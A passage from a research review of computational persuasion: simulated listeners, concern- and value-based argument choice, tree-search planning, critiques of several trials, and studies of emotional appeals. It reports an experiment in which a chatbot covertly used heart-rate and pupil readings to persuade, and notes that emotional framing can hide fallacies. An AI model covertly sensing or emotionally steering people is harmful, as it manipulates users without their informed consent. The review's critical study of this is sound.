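In a more direct test, the researchers gave each simulated listener a real participant's starting beliefs and compared the final beliefs of the two. The network's average error was 0.1429, against 0.1454 for the plain language model, so its earlier advantage almost disappeared. Predicting each participant's final beliefs from those of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.1507. A simulation that stays close to typical answers can have a smaller average error than a real person, whose answers vary more, so the lower error does not show that the simulations are more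 human than people. The researchers treat this result as a pilot.

The network and the plain language model differed most clearly when the persuader gave no reasons and only repeated that the claim was true or false. The network's belief changed less than it did in response to GPT-5's arguments, while the plain model's belief changed more. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain model's belief ended at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments but at 0.92 after repetition alone. The study did not test repetition on people, but it probably would not persuade them more than reasons would.

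Language models playing the listener can also be much easier to persuade in one direction than the other. The version given the related beliefs went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite, it stayed at 0.99.

### Learning from an unrealistic listener

These errors matter because developers can use simulated listeners to choose or train a persuader. Moore and colleagues ranked five recent language models and the repeating persuader by how far they moved each simulated listener. The repeating persuader came second out of six when the plain language model simulated the listener, first when the model also saw the related beliefs, and last with the network. A developer who relied on either of the first two rankings could conclude that making arguments has little benefit. Training makes the problem worse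 because it rewards a persuader for whatever moves the simulated listener, including exploiting the simulation's errors.

Chen and colleagues asked eight language models to judge whether each reply in the ChangeMyView data had changed the poster's mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A computational persuader might pick up the same habits. Some of the disagreement between the models and the posters may come from the forum, since a poster might ignore a good reply or never read it. But the models' judgments matched one another much more closely than they matched people's, so averaging several models would probably preserve their shared mistakes.

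A controlled experiment avoids the problem of unread replies. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the United Kingdom read comments on three topics and report their opinions before and after. Six language models then simulated each person. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's actual opinions did, but by smaller amounts. The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing.

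The models needed to know the person's starting opinion. When they did, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in either direction, although their average error for an individual was still between 0.64 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale. They failed when they had to infer that opinion from the person's demographics and personality. Profile-based tailoring often relies on the same kind of information, so it may have the same weakness.

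Errors in predicting belief changes also limit how far ahead a system can usefully simulate a conversation. Over several rounds, each update starts from an opinion that the previous update may have got wrong, which Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift". The same can happen when a persuasion system rehearses a long dialogue. The fees system simulates the listener by sampling which objections they believe, ranking these by belief and concerns, and randomly withholding some. More rehearsals reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot correct a wrong estimate of the listener's starting belief or a wrong rule for updating it. Asking the real listener what they now think can correct the estimate, but adds a question to the conversation.

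## Choosing the next argument from the listener's beliefs and concerns

The fees system predicts how strongly the listener would believe the goal after each possible reply. It chooses a reply based on both this prediction and how well the arguments fit the listener's concerns, because people can agree with an argument and remain unmoved by it.

### Concerns and preferences

A concern can be something the listener wants to keep, such as good health during the exam period, or something they want to achieve, such as good grades. In the formal model, each argument has a set of concerns, and a preference relation for each listener represents which concerns matter more to them.

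A label shows only that an argument relates to a concern. "Cycling will improve your health" and "Cycling will cause you to breathe in a lot of exhaust pollution" both have the label "health", although one argues for cycling and the other against it. This matters little when a system chooses among its own replies, because they all support the same goal.

In *Comfort or safety?* (2019), Emmanuel Hadoux and Anthony Hunter give an example of choosing an argument based on the listener's concerns. A student tells a doctor that sport is boring. The doctor could reply that sport helps people study, or that it is a good way to make friends. Both replies also mention physical health, which this student ranks low. The student cares somewhat about social life and a great deal about getting a good degree, so the doctor should give the reply about studying.

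For the fees system, Hadoux and colleagues listed concerns by considering who has a stake in tuition fees. The list includes student finances, government finances, fairness and the quality of education. They mention 12 concerns but describe 11. At least 40 people then labelled each argument with one to three concerns. The researchers kept a label if it received more than half as many votes as the argument's most popular label. For example, if the most popular label was "employment" with 20 votes, any other concern needed at least 11.

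People agree moderately on such labels. In the cycling study, 18 people chose one of eight concerns for each argument, and their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

### Values that block an attack

Concerns resemble the values in Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation. *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* starts from moral and legal disputes, where two arguments can conflict without either side having a reason to withdraw. Besides being sound or unsound, an argument has a force that comes from the value it promotes. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman in holding that argument in such disputes serves to persuade rather than to prove.

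The framework adds three things to an argument graph: a set of values, a function val that gives each argument one value, and a strict ranking of the values for each audience. An attack by a on b succeeds for an audience unless the audience ranks val(b) above val(a). In the notation of *From Contexts to Values* (2026), the attacks that succeed for audience p are

Rₚ = {(a, b) ∈ R : val(b) ⊁ₚ val(a)}

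Take two arguments about tuition fees:

- A: Fees should go, because they leave graduates with massive debts. (Value: student finances)
- B: Without fees, people who never went to university would pay more tax, which is unfair. (Value: fairness)

Argument B, which promotes fairness, attacks argument A, which promotes student finances. The attack succeeds and A is rejected if the audience puts fairness first, but if the audience puts student finances first, the attack fails and the audience can accept both arguments. If both arguments promoted the same value, the attack would succeed for every audience.

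Values therefore remove arrows from the graph, whereas concerns leave the graph unchanged and affect what the system says. Suppose a listener puts student finances first and has just raised A. A value-based system can work out that B will not defeat A. A concern-based system looks for a reply that is also about student finances, such as one about how graduates repay their loans. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes values as social purposes, while a concern can be as mundane as having to change clothes after cycling to work. Value-based frameworks also do not represent degrees of belief. A listener might put fairness first and still reject B because they doubt that taxes would rise.

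*From Contexts to Values* uses a more general framework in which any context, not only a ranking of values, can determine which attacks succeed. Some arguments are acceptable in every context, some in none, and the rest only in certain contexts. If each context represents a possible listener, a system needs a user model only for the arguments in the last group. However, this is true only of listeners who follow the formal test, which many people don't do.

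### Predicting concerns from a questionnaire

The fees system predicted preferences from the short questionnaire participants completed before the conversation. The questionnaire's ten personality items measure five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Hadoux and colleagues trained a separate decision tree for each pair of concerns to sort people into groups by their answers. The tree for the economy and fairness, for example, splits people by conscientiousness and neuroticism. Each tree records the share of each final group that ranked one concern above the other, and assigns that number to new listeners whose answers place them in the group. The 11 concerns form 55 pairs, and the researchers had 110 people to learn from, so they limited how finely each tree could divide people.

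The cycling study used the same method, but profiles added little to its predictions. The argument graph required 22 comparisons between concerns, and for 17 of them the prediction was the same whatever the person's answers. Only five depended on the profile, so most of the tailoring relied on what people in general care about.

Hadoux and Hunter report that the trees had an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.37 for random guesses weighted by how common each answer was. They also say this guessing did better than always predicting the most common answer. That is hard to reconcile with the 17 fixed predictions, because a tree that gives everyone the same answer would normally give the most common one. The comparison is weak evidence that personality and demographics helped.

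People's preferences may also lack the order that the model assumes. When 49 people compared pairs of concerns about bicycling, 27 gave answers with so many ties, cycles or refusals to compare that no concern ranked first. In a cycle, someone might prefer safety to comfort, comfort to saving time, and saving time to safety. In the fees study, people were asked to rank the whole list, which rules out cycles but may have made some people invent an order.

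*Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) found that demographics didn't predict which kind of argument people chose, but the reasons they gave did. The study asked 100 meat eaters for their age, gender, education, occupation and number of children, then showed them arguments for eating less meat and asked which ones appealed to them and why. The 28 people who mentioned only health had selected 71% of the arguments about personal consequences and 21% of the others. They explained their choices after making them, so some match was to be expected. That doesn't explain why demographics failed to predict the choices, and this result counts against predicting people's concerns from a demographic profile.

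### Scoring a conversation

To compare possible conversations, the fees system needs a number for how well its arguments fit the listener's concerns. The concern score compares the concerns it addressed with those it passed over. PrefScore(C′, C) is the share of people who prefer concern C′ to concern C. For each of the system's turns after the opening one, the calculation is:

1. List the concerns of the arguments the system chose.
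2. List the concerns that appear only in the replies it could have given instead.
3. For every pair made of one concern from each list, take the share of people who prefer the concern the system passed over, and average these shares.
4. Subtract the average from 1.

The concern score is the mean over the turns. In an example from Hadoux and colleagues, the system has two turns after stating its goal, and each relevant PrefScore is 1/4.

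| | Concerns addressed | Concerns passed over | Average PrefScore | Score for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First reply** | C₂, C₃ | C₁, C₄ | (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 4 = 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Second reply** | C₂ | C₃ | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The concern score is therefore 3/4. The published example mistakenly gives a quarter as the share of people who prefer C₂ to C₃, but the calculation is correct only if a quarter prefer C₃ to C₂. With the published figure, at least three quarters would favour C₃, so the second reply would score at most 1/4 and the total would be at most 1/2.

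Hadoux and colleagues wanted the score to favour arguments that focus on a few important concerns. It often does, because adding a minor concern to an argument usually raises the average in step 3, which lowers the score. But a turn gets the maximum score whenever the system doesn't pass over any concern. This happens when only one reply is available, or when the chosen reply covers every concern that the other available replies cover, even if the listener cares about just one of them.

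The system then multiplies the concern score by the predicted final belief in the goal, which it calculates with the attack-and-recovery rule:

Reward = ConcernScore × reinst(goal)

The reward is the concern score multiplied by the final belief, so a concern score of 0.75 and a final belief of 0.8 give a reward of 0.6. If either number is low, the reward is low. The system can also choose a conversation that it predicts will leave the listener unconvinced over one that it predicts will succeed. A concern score of 1 and a final belief of 0.45 give a reward of 0.45, while a concern score of 0.6 and a final belief of 0.7 give only 0.42, even though the listener believes the goal only at the end of the second conversation.

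The problem arises because concerns don't affect belief in this model. If addressing a concern makes an argument more persuasive, the predicted belief should already be higher, making a separate factor unnecessary. Hadoux and colleagues present the product as one simple option among many. A designer could replace either factor or add another, such as the emotions an argument is likely to evoke.

### Searching through possible conversations

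The cycling system picked the best-matching reply at each turn without looking ahead. This can go wrong when an attractive reply invites a strong objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smoker is worried about gaining weight and the system can offer either a healthy eating course or a set of recipes. The course has a concern score of 0.9. It leads to a final belief of 0.88 if the smoker accepts it, but there is a 50% chance that they will say they have no time, which leaves the belief at 0.32. The expected belief is therefore 0.6, and the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The recipes have a concern score of 0.8 and lead to a belief of 0.75 with no further objection, so their reward is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A system that considers only the next reply offers the course because its concern score is higher, while one that looks ahead offers the recipes.

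The fees system plans ahead using a different kind of decision tree, in which every path is a complete conversation. The system chooses what to say at some points in the tree, and can only predict what the listener will say at the others.

The menus make this tree very large. With five objections on a menu, the listener can tick any of 31 combinations, agree with the system, or disagree for an unlisted reason, which makes 33 possible responses. Three such menus allow 35,937 sequences of responses, even if the system has only one reply each time.

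The protocol limits how much real conversations can grow. After its reply to the first menu, the system can open at most two lines of argument that the listener could continue, though it can add any number of arguments that have no counterargument in the graph. In one long conversation, the listener raised four objections, the system answered all four, and the listener raised eight more. The system gave four replies, the listener raised three further objections, and the system ended with two arguments, leaving five of the listener's objections unanswered.

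Most formal protocols follow one objection to its end before starting on the next. Hadoux and colleagues wanted to answer objections soon after the listener raised them, partly because listeners can disengage if a long exchange about one objection delays the answer to their main concern. In about 70% of conversations, each turn had only one argument, so the two approaches would not have differed.

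Since the system cannot examine the whole tree, it samples it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each rehearsal has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current point in the conversation, the system follows a path through the part of the tree it has already built. It chooses its own replies and simulates the listener's.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of that part, it adds the positions that could come next.
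3. **Simulation.** It plays out the rest of the conversation without adding anything more to the tree.
4. **Backpropagation.** It calculates the reward for the finished conversation and uses it to update the average for every choice along the path.

In the selection phase, the system has to balance replies that have done well against replies it has hardly tried. It uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the reply with the highest value of

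average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of rehearsals that have reached this point, and n is the number in which the system tried the reply. Suppose one reply has an average reward of 0.60 after 50 tries and another has 0.50 after 5. Their values are about 1.00 and 1.77, so the system tries the second reply next. As n grows, the bonus shrinks and the average reward counts for more.

Before each move, the fees system simulated the rest of the conversation 1,000 times, then gave the reply with the highest average reward. Participants waited between half a second and five seconds. After they answered, the system searched again from that point in the conversation, so it never had to follow a fixed plan.

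Hadoux and colleagues also discuss two other planning methods. Elizabeth Black, Amanda Coles and Christopher Hampson used automated planning to find strategies with a known probability of succeeding whatever the listener says. This gives a guarantee that sampling cannot, provided the persuader's uncertainty about the listener is accurate. A partially observable Markov decision process tracks the probability of each of the listener's possible hidden states and calculates the best move for every set of probabilities. It is more powerful than tree search in some respects, but the number of states grows too quickly for large argument graphs.

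### The university-fees trial

Hadoux and colleagues tested the complete system on British adults aged 18 to 70, recruited online. Of 261 participants, 126 provided usable conversations with the tailoring system and 119 with a baseline that picked its counterarguments at random. Both systems used the same arguments and protocol. Before and after the conversation, participants used a slider to rate their position on abolishing the £9,000 fee from −3 (against) to 3 (for). They could not choose 0 before the conversation, and the system always argued against the side they chose.

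| | Tailored replies | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 126 | 119 |
| **Mean shift towards the goal** | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| **Moved towards the goal** | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| **Did not move** | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| **Moved away from the goal** | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| **Mean shift when the system answered every objection** | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| **Mean shift in the other conversations** | 0.152 | 0.022 |

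Both shifts were small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the tailored system moved people by 2.7 points and the random one by 2.3.

The researchers conclude that tailoring helped because the shift was statistically significant for the tailored system (p = 0.018) but not for the baseline (p = 0.836). This does not follow, because two shifts of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Showing that one system is better requires a test that compares the two systems directly.

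The overall p-values also seem to have been miscalculated. Success meant moving the slider left for people who began in favour of abolition, and right for everyone else. In both groups the average shift was towards the system's goal, yet the reported test statistics point in opposite directions, which suggests the tests used the raw slider positions. If so, successes in one group cancelled successes in the other. Among the 94 baseline participants who began in favour of abolition, the p-value was 0.165. Adding the other 25, who on average moved even further towards the goal, should have lowered the p-value, but it rose to 0.836.

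The results for people who began in favour of abolition avoid this problem, since success meant the same thing for all of them. Their mean shift was 0.146 with the tailored system (p = 0.004) and 0.094 with the baseline. This is the most favourable evidence for tailoring in the trial, but it is not a test of the difference between the two systems.

The 2023 journal version compares the two groups' final beliefs and finds no detectable difference (p = 0.986). It does not compare how far people moved. That would be a more sensitive test, because opinions on fees vary far more from person to person than a short conversation changes them. As a rough check, 51.6% of one group and 48.7% of the other moved in the right direction. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three.

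The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because with about 120 people in each group it could reliably detect only gaps of around 18 percentage points or more. Detecting a three-point gap would take nearly 5,000 people per group. Later trials of language models recruited far more participants.

The paper reports that 55.77% of people who used the tailored system moved towards the goal, but according to its tables, this figure covers only conversations in which the system answered every objection. The baseline's figure for such conversations was 49.4%, although its mean shift was larger. Neither measure gives a fair test of tailoring, because the systems influenced which conversations were included. The tailored system answered every objection in 83% of its conversations, and the baseline did so in 65%.

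The baseline left an objection unanswered in 19% of its conversations, although the graph contained plenty of arguments, compared with 2% for the tailored system. This is a problem for the whole trial because, if people dislike being ignored, the tailored system had an advantage unrelated to their beliefs or concerns. A better baseline would answer the same objections as the tailored system and randomize only the choice of reply. Hadoux and colleagues instead suggest testing beliefs and concerns separately. They did not check whether the concerns they predicted for each listener matched what people argued about in the fees conversations.

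In the abstract of a 2021 preprint, Hadoux and colleagues called the tailored system "superior" to the baseline. In the journal abstract, they said only that they compared the two, which is closer to what the data support, but in the discussion they still said that the strategic choices outperformed the baseline.

### Trials of concerns alone

Three earlier studies tested systems that used the listener's concerns but had no model of belief, and all three reported larger effects. In the cycling study, the system tried to convince people who drove or took public transport that they should cycle to work. Hadoux and Hunter recruited 100 people and analysed data from 99. On a scale from −5 to 5, the 50 people who talked to the concern-based system moved an average of 0.33 towards the goal, while the 49 who received random replies moved an average of 0.06 away from it.

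Most of the difference came from people who moved away from the goal, who made up 12% of participants with the concern-based system and 24% with the baseline. The shares who moved towards it were similar, at 26% and 22%. Most participants already agreed with the goal, which left limited room for persuasion. The conversations were also very short, averaging 4.2 messages across both sides. Since the first message was always the goal, the system's choice of reply could typically matter in only one turn.

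Hadoux and Hunter report a significant difference, with a p-value below 0.035. Their test treats the results of the concern-based group as exact expected values, as if another 50 people would have given identical results. A standard test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.27 for the same data, so the study is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Chalaguine and colleagues used chatbots to try to persuade meat eaters to eat less meat. Each chatbot first asked whether the person cared more about their own health or about the environment and animals, then presented 12 arguments. All 12 matched the person's answer in the tailored version, compared with six in the baseline. Participants said before and after the chat whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would".

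With 50 people in each group, the average change was 0.64 of a step for the tailored version and 0.20 for the baseline. A second, more irritating pair of chatbots asked "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever someone agreed with an argument. The average changes were smaller with this pair, at 0.44 for the tailored version and 0.10 for the baseline. Ten people who used a baseline chatbot became less willing to cut down on meat, and nobody who used a tailored one did.

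The chatbots could not understand anything people typed, so this effect did not depend on answering objections well. People also did not find the matching arguments easier to accept. In the first pair of chatbots, participants disagreed with about 3.5 of the 12 arguments in both versions. This is good evidence for recording concerns separately from beliefs, because matching affected people's intentions but not how often they agreed with the arguments. However, the measure was people's stated intentions immediately after the chat, and someone who has just named health as their main concern may feel some pressure to respond to 12 arguments about health.

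The third system inferred the concern from the listener's own words. Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, built a chatbot that argued for keeping university fees and let people type freely. It drew on a graph from a collection of 1,288 arguments that members of the public had written. For each message, the chatbot went through these steps:

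1. It converted the message into a list of numbers and looked for the argument in the graph with the most similar list.
2. A classifier assigned the message to one of five concerns. Words such as "loan" and "debt" indicated student finance, for example, and "affordable" indicated fairness.
3. If the graph contained a counterargument about the same concern, the chatbot used it.
4. Otherwise it used one of seven general arguments for keeping fees.

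The baseline chatbot chose its counterarguments at random. After talking to it, 4 of 50 people had moved towards keeping fees and 5 had moved away. After talking to the concern-based chatbot, 23 of 50 had moved towards keeping fees and 1 had moved away. The concern-based chatbot's arguments seemed relevant to 31 people, compared with 21 for the baseline, but people did not feel any better understood.

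This is a large effect for a fairly small difference between the chatbots. The chatbot gave an average of 12 arguments per chat, and seven of these were the general ones, so matching could affect only about five. The groups may also have differed from the start. Chalaguine and Hunter trained the concern classifier on messages from the baseline chats, so the baseline group came first, and they cannot have randomly assigned people to the two chatbots at the same time. The result needs a replication with random assignment, especially since the randomised comparison of strategies in the fees trial, on the same topic, found almost no difference.

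*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots (2024)*, a survey of the field, describes a 2021 successor in which the same two researchers organised a small graph around concerns. They concluded that a persuasive chatbot does not need many arguments. Such chatbots would then take much less work to build, since a designer could write a few good arguments for each common concern.

Across the four studies, tailoring appeared to help most when listeners revealed their concerns themselves, by answering a question or in their own messages, and least in the two studies that predicted concerns from a questionnaire about personality and background. The studies also differed in their topics, measures and baselines, so this pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would use one set of arguments and randomly assign people to a system that asks about their concerns, one that predicts them, or one that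 uses the average person's ranking for everyone. If the last two worked equally well, the personality questionnaire would be unnecessary.

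## Reading and using the listener's emotions

A reply can fit the listener's beliefs and concerns and still fail because of how it makes them feel. The student who fears gaining weight may be embarrassed about it, and a casual mention of healthy eating could make that worse. A system that takes feelings into account has to estimate how the listener feels now, predict how an argument will make them feel, and choose or word its arguments accordingly. Being good at one of these tasks does not make a system good at the others. For example, it might detect from a heart-rate monitor that the student is tense, but be unable to predict whether a warning about lung cancer would lead them to join the programme or to light a cigarette.

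Most of the research concerns emotional appeals, in which a persuader tries to evoke emotions that support an argument's claim. Chalaguine and colleagues give several examples from health persuasion. A persuader might tell a runner that finishing a marathon will bring elation, or tell people that they need not worry about catching flu this year if they have the vaccine. Office workers might be told that they will feel left out if they skip the exercise classes their colleagues attend.

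### Scoring the words of an argument

A simple way to predict an argument's emotional effect is to look up emotional ratings of its words. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) gives average ratings of individual words on three scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from feeling controlled to feeling in control. Chalaguine and colleagues illustrate the scales with "murder" and "sunshine" for low and high valence, "dull" and "terrorism" for low and high arousal, and "earthquake" and "smile" for low and high dominance.

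In 2018 Emmanuel Hadoux, Anthony Hunter and Jean-Baptiste Corrégé used word ratings of this kind to give arguments an emotion score. They treated choosing an argument as a multi-criteria decision, in which each option has separate scores for belief and emotion and a decision rule trades them off.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A smoker could hear either of two replies about the healthy eating course: "You will enjoy cooking with friends" or "Doctors tested the course and people's weight stayed stable". The system averages the valence of the main words on a scale from 1 to 9, then subtracts 1 and divides by 8 to get a score from 0 to 1. It combines this with the predicted belief in the persuasion goal, using a weight w:

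Total = w × belief + (1 − w) × emotion score

| | Cooking with friends | Tested by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Valence of main words** | enjoy 8, cooking 6, friends 7 | doctors 5, tested 4, course 5, people 6, weight 4, stayed 5, stable 6 |
| **Average valence** | 7 | 5 |
| **Emotion score** | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Predicted belief** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Total with w = 0.5** | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| **Total with w = 0.8** | 0.63 | 0.74 |

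The system selects the friendly reply when w is below about 0.56 and the medical one when it is above. The formula doesn't determine w, so a designer would need data on how listeners respond. A more cautious rule would discard only replies that score worse on both criteria, but it would keep both of these.

The example also assumes that pleasant words are better, which is wrong for a warning. A persuader arguing about lung cancer uses unpleasant, arousing words to alarm the listener. Hadoux, Hunter and Corrégé therefore drew on psychological research for their decision rules, including work on how valence and arousal interact.

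A more basic weakness of looking up words is that it can misjudge an argument's emotional appeal, as two arguments from Chalaguine and colleagues show. The flu-vaccine argument offers relief, but "worry" and "flu" would both lower its valence score. The other argument appeals strongly to fear or regret by having a woman imagine how she would feel if she found out that she had cervical cancer only once it had advanced, yet almost all of its words are neutral.

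A word list also gives an argument the same score for everyone. Appraisal theory, which *Categorical Emotions or Appraisals* (2025) applies to arguments, holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, so people can react differently to the same one. Smith and Ellsworth showed in 1985 that six such evaluations could account for 15 emotions. They include how pleasant the event is, how much effort it will take and how certain the person feels about it. Anger and fear tend to go with high expected effort, and hope with low certainty. A student who expects the healthy eating course to be easy might feel hopeful about it, while one who expects a daily struggle might dread it. A system could record expected effort in its user model and use it to predict different reactions from the two students.

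### Portia

An earlier system, Portia, had already combined emotional appeals with a model of the individual listener. Irene Mazzotta, Fiorella de Rosis and Valeria Carofiglio described it in 2007 as a way to persuade people to eat more healthily. It could use rational appeals, emotional appeals or a mixture. A rational message might tell someone who cares about their health that fruit lowers the risk of disease, while an emotional one might describe the pleasure of sharing a good meal with friends to someone who cares more about company.

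Portia represented the listener with a Bayesian network that linked what the person probably valued and believed to their intention to change. Before sending a message, it could calculate how much more likely the listener would be to form that intention if they accepted the message. This treats emotion as part of how an argument persuades, whereas a weighted total adds it afterwards. However, Portia planned its messages in advance and could not answer a listener's counterarguments, while the fees system answers objections but does not record emotion.

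### Do emotional appeals persuade?

*Emotions in Argumentation* (Benlamine, Chaouachi and colleagues, 2015) studied 20 people as they debated, estimating their emotions from electrical brain activity recorded at the scalp and from automated analysis of their faces. Particular emotions were correlated with the number and strength of the arguments, attacks and statements of support people exchanged. The correlations do not show which came first, since anger can both prompt an attack and result from one. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) summarises this experiment and a 2017 follow-up as evidence that appealing to emotion was the most effective strategy, but 20 people are too few to settle that.

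In a much larger collection, Fromm and colleagues instead found no significant difference in quality ratings between emotional arguments and the rest. They trained a model to label arguments as emotional or not, and applied it to more than 40,000 arguments that people had already rated. However, most of the ratings came from people judging whether they would recommend an argument to a friend giving a speech, whatever their own opinion, and a listener could be moved by an argument they would not recommend.

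Comparing different arguments is also a poor way to isolate the effect of emotion. In one pair of examples from Fromm and colleagues, an emotional argument that polygamy makes for unhappy relationships scored 0.66, while an unemotional argument that polygamy makes raising children easier scored 0.84. The two arguments take opposite sides and give different reasons, so the difference in scores could have nothing to do with emotion.

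Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, varied how emotional arguments were while keeping their content the same. They collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of an issue, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Raters compared a sample of the originals with their rewrites and rated the similarity of their content 4.5 out of 5 on average.

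Participants compared each version of an argument, the original and the rewrite, with the other argument in the pair. They never compared the two versions with each other, because that would have made the purpose obvious and invited them to apply their views on whether emotion should count. Chen and Eger found that the ranking stayed the same when the emotion changed in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset.

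In the remaining cases, the effect of emotion varied with the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, more emotion increased convincingness more often than it reduced it, by about 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debate portal, each outcome occurred in about 18% of cases. In a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, emotion reduced convincingness in 30% of cases and increased it in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for more factual evidence.

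The differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves, because people who make the same comparison twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, which adds cases to both sides. An argument can also become more convincing without overtaking the one it is compared with, and such cases count as unchanged. The net result is a modest benefit in parliamentary speeches and a larger negative effect in the set that included health, the subject for which researchers have most often built persuasion systems. This is a concern for designers who assume that a warmer or more alarming version of an argument will work better.

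*Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, a 2025 regression study, attributes differences in the effect of emotion to how speakers use it rhetorically, not to the domain the argument comes from. A politician who describes one refugee's journey and a columnist who calls the opposing side heartless both use emotion, but in different ways that a single measure of intensity would not distinguish.

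Averages can hide differences between listeners too. In 2017 Stephanie Lukin and colleagues compared emotional with factual arguments and measured their audience on the same five personality traits as the fees system. Emotional arguments worked better with some people, particularly those who scored high on conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness. Using a personality test to choose between emotional and factual arguments is therefore more plausible than using it to predict whether someone cares more about fairness or the economy, though a difference between groups can still be a poor guide to an individual.

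Emotion may also persuade by making bad reasoning harder to notice. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) used language models to add emotional framing to fallacious arguments, for instance by adding enjoyable imagery to an argument that something must be right because it is popular. People were worse at detecting fallacies in the emotional versions. A system that chose its wording only for persuasiveness could therefore learn to use emotion to hide flaws in its arguments.

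### A chatbot that read heart rate and pupil size

None of these experiments on wording adapted a conversation to the listener's current emotional state. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tried this with a virtual-reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university. Each participant chose four topics they had clear opinions on and talked about each one aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model argued against them in replies of at most two sentences.

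In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received headset measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with the person's resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset in all four conversations, so they could not tell the two versions apart by the equipment.

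Participants had one conversation of each kind before the experimenter told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and one more of each kind afterward. They rated each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 7, and rated their agreement with the topic before and after.

When the sensing was secret, it raised the chatbot's average persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points, from 2.33 to 3.75 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The higher rating is still slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

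To analyze changes in opinion, Wei and colleagues pooled the conversations from before and after the disclosure, leaving out three in which the participant had started at the neutral midpoint.

| Change in opinion | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| **Towards the chatbot** | 25 (53%) | 12 (26%) |
| **None** | 16 (34%) | 28 (61%) |
| **Away from the chatbot** | 6 (13%) | 6 (13%) |

Sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on the seven-point scale. That equals about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 18. With only 24 people, the true effect could be very small.

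After the disclosure, ratings fell and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, but how far opinions moved did not clearly change. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed to the drop, and it is uncertain how well disclosure works as a safeguard. One participant said that even after being told about the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

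Wei and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot identified anyone's emotions correctly. A racing heart can accompany fear, excitement or irritation, and they describe the signals as ambiguous. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the signals from the effect of the instructions that came with them. In a preliminary test, four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies adapted to emotion. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both signals and instructions, 15.1% when it had only instructions and 2.8% when it had only signals. The model evidently needed some signal data to act on, but the data may not have had to be accurate.

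With sensing, the conversations were also slightly shorter, and 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. Participants may have been more impressed by a chatbot that made assertions than by one that kept asking questions. They also discussed a different topic in each conversation, which adds another source of variation.

A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's signals. If this control persuaded people just as well, the benefit would come from the instructions to look for a mood and pick a tone, and the headset would be unnecessary. The experiment would also need a current model and many more participants. The result is a reason to take bodily sensing seriously, but it is not evidence that a chatbot can read a listener's feelings and use them.

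### When an emotional appeal is justified

An emotional appeal can work on a listener without giving them a good reason to accept the claim. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, draw on philosophy to set two conditions for a justified appeal. The argument's premises must justify its claim, and they must also justify the emotion. The condition on emotion has three parts:

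- The type of emotion fits the situation, as fear fits danger.
- Its strength is in proportion to what the evidence shows.
- The appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms.

Suppose a system tells the student, "Smoking will kill you, so join our programme." Its evidence is that around half of lifelong smokers die early, a fact Chalaguine and colleagues list for use in health persuasion. Fear is the right type of emotion because the danger is serious, and most people would probably accept a health service warning an adult this way. But "will kill you" presents early death as certain, when it happens to about half of lifelong smokers, so the appeal is stronger than the evidence allows.

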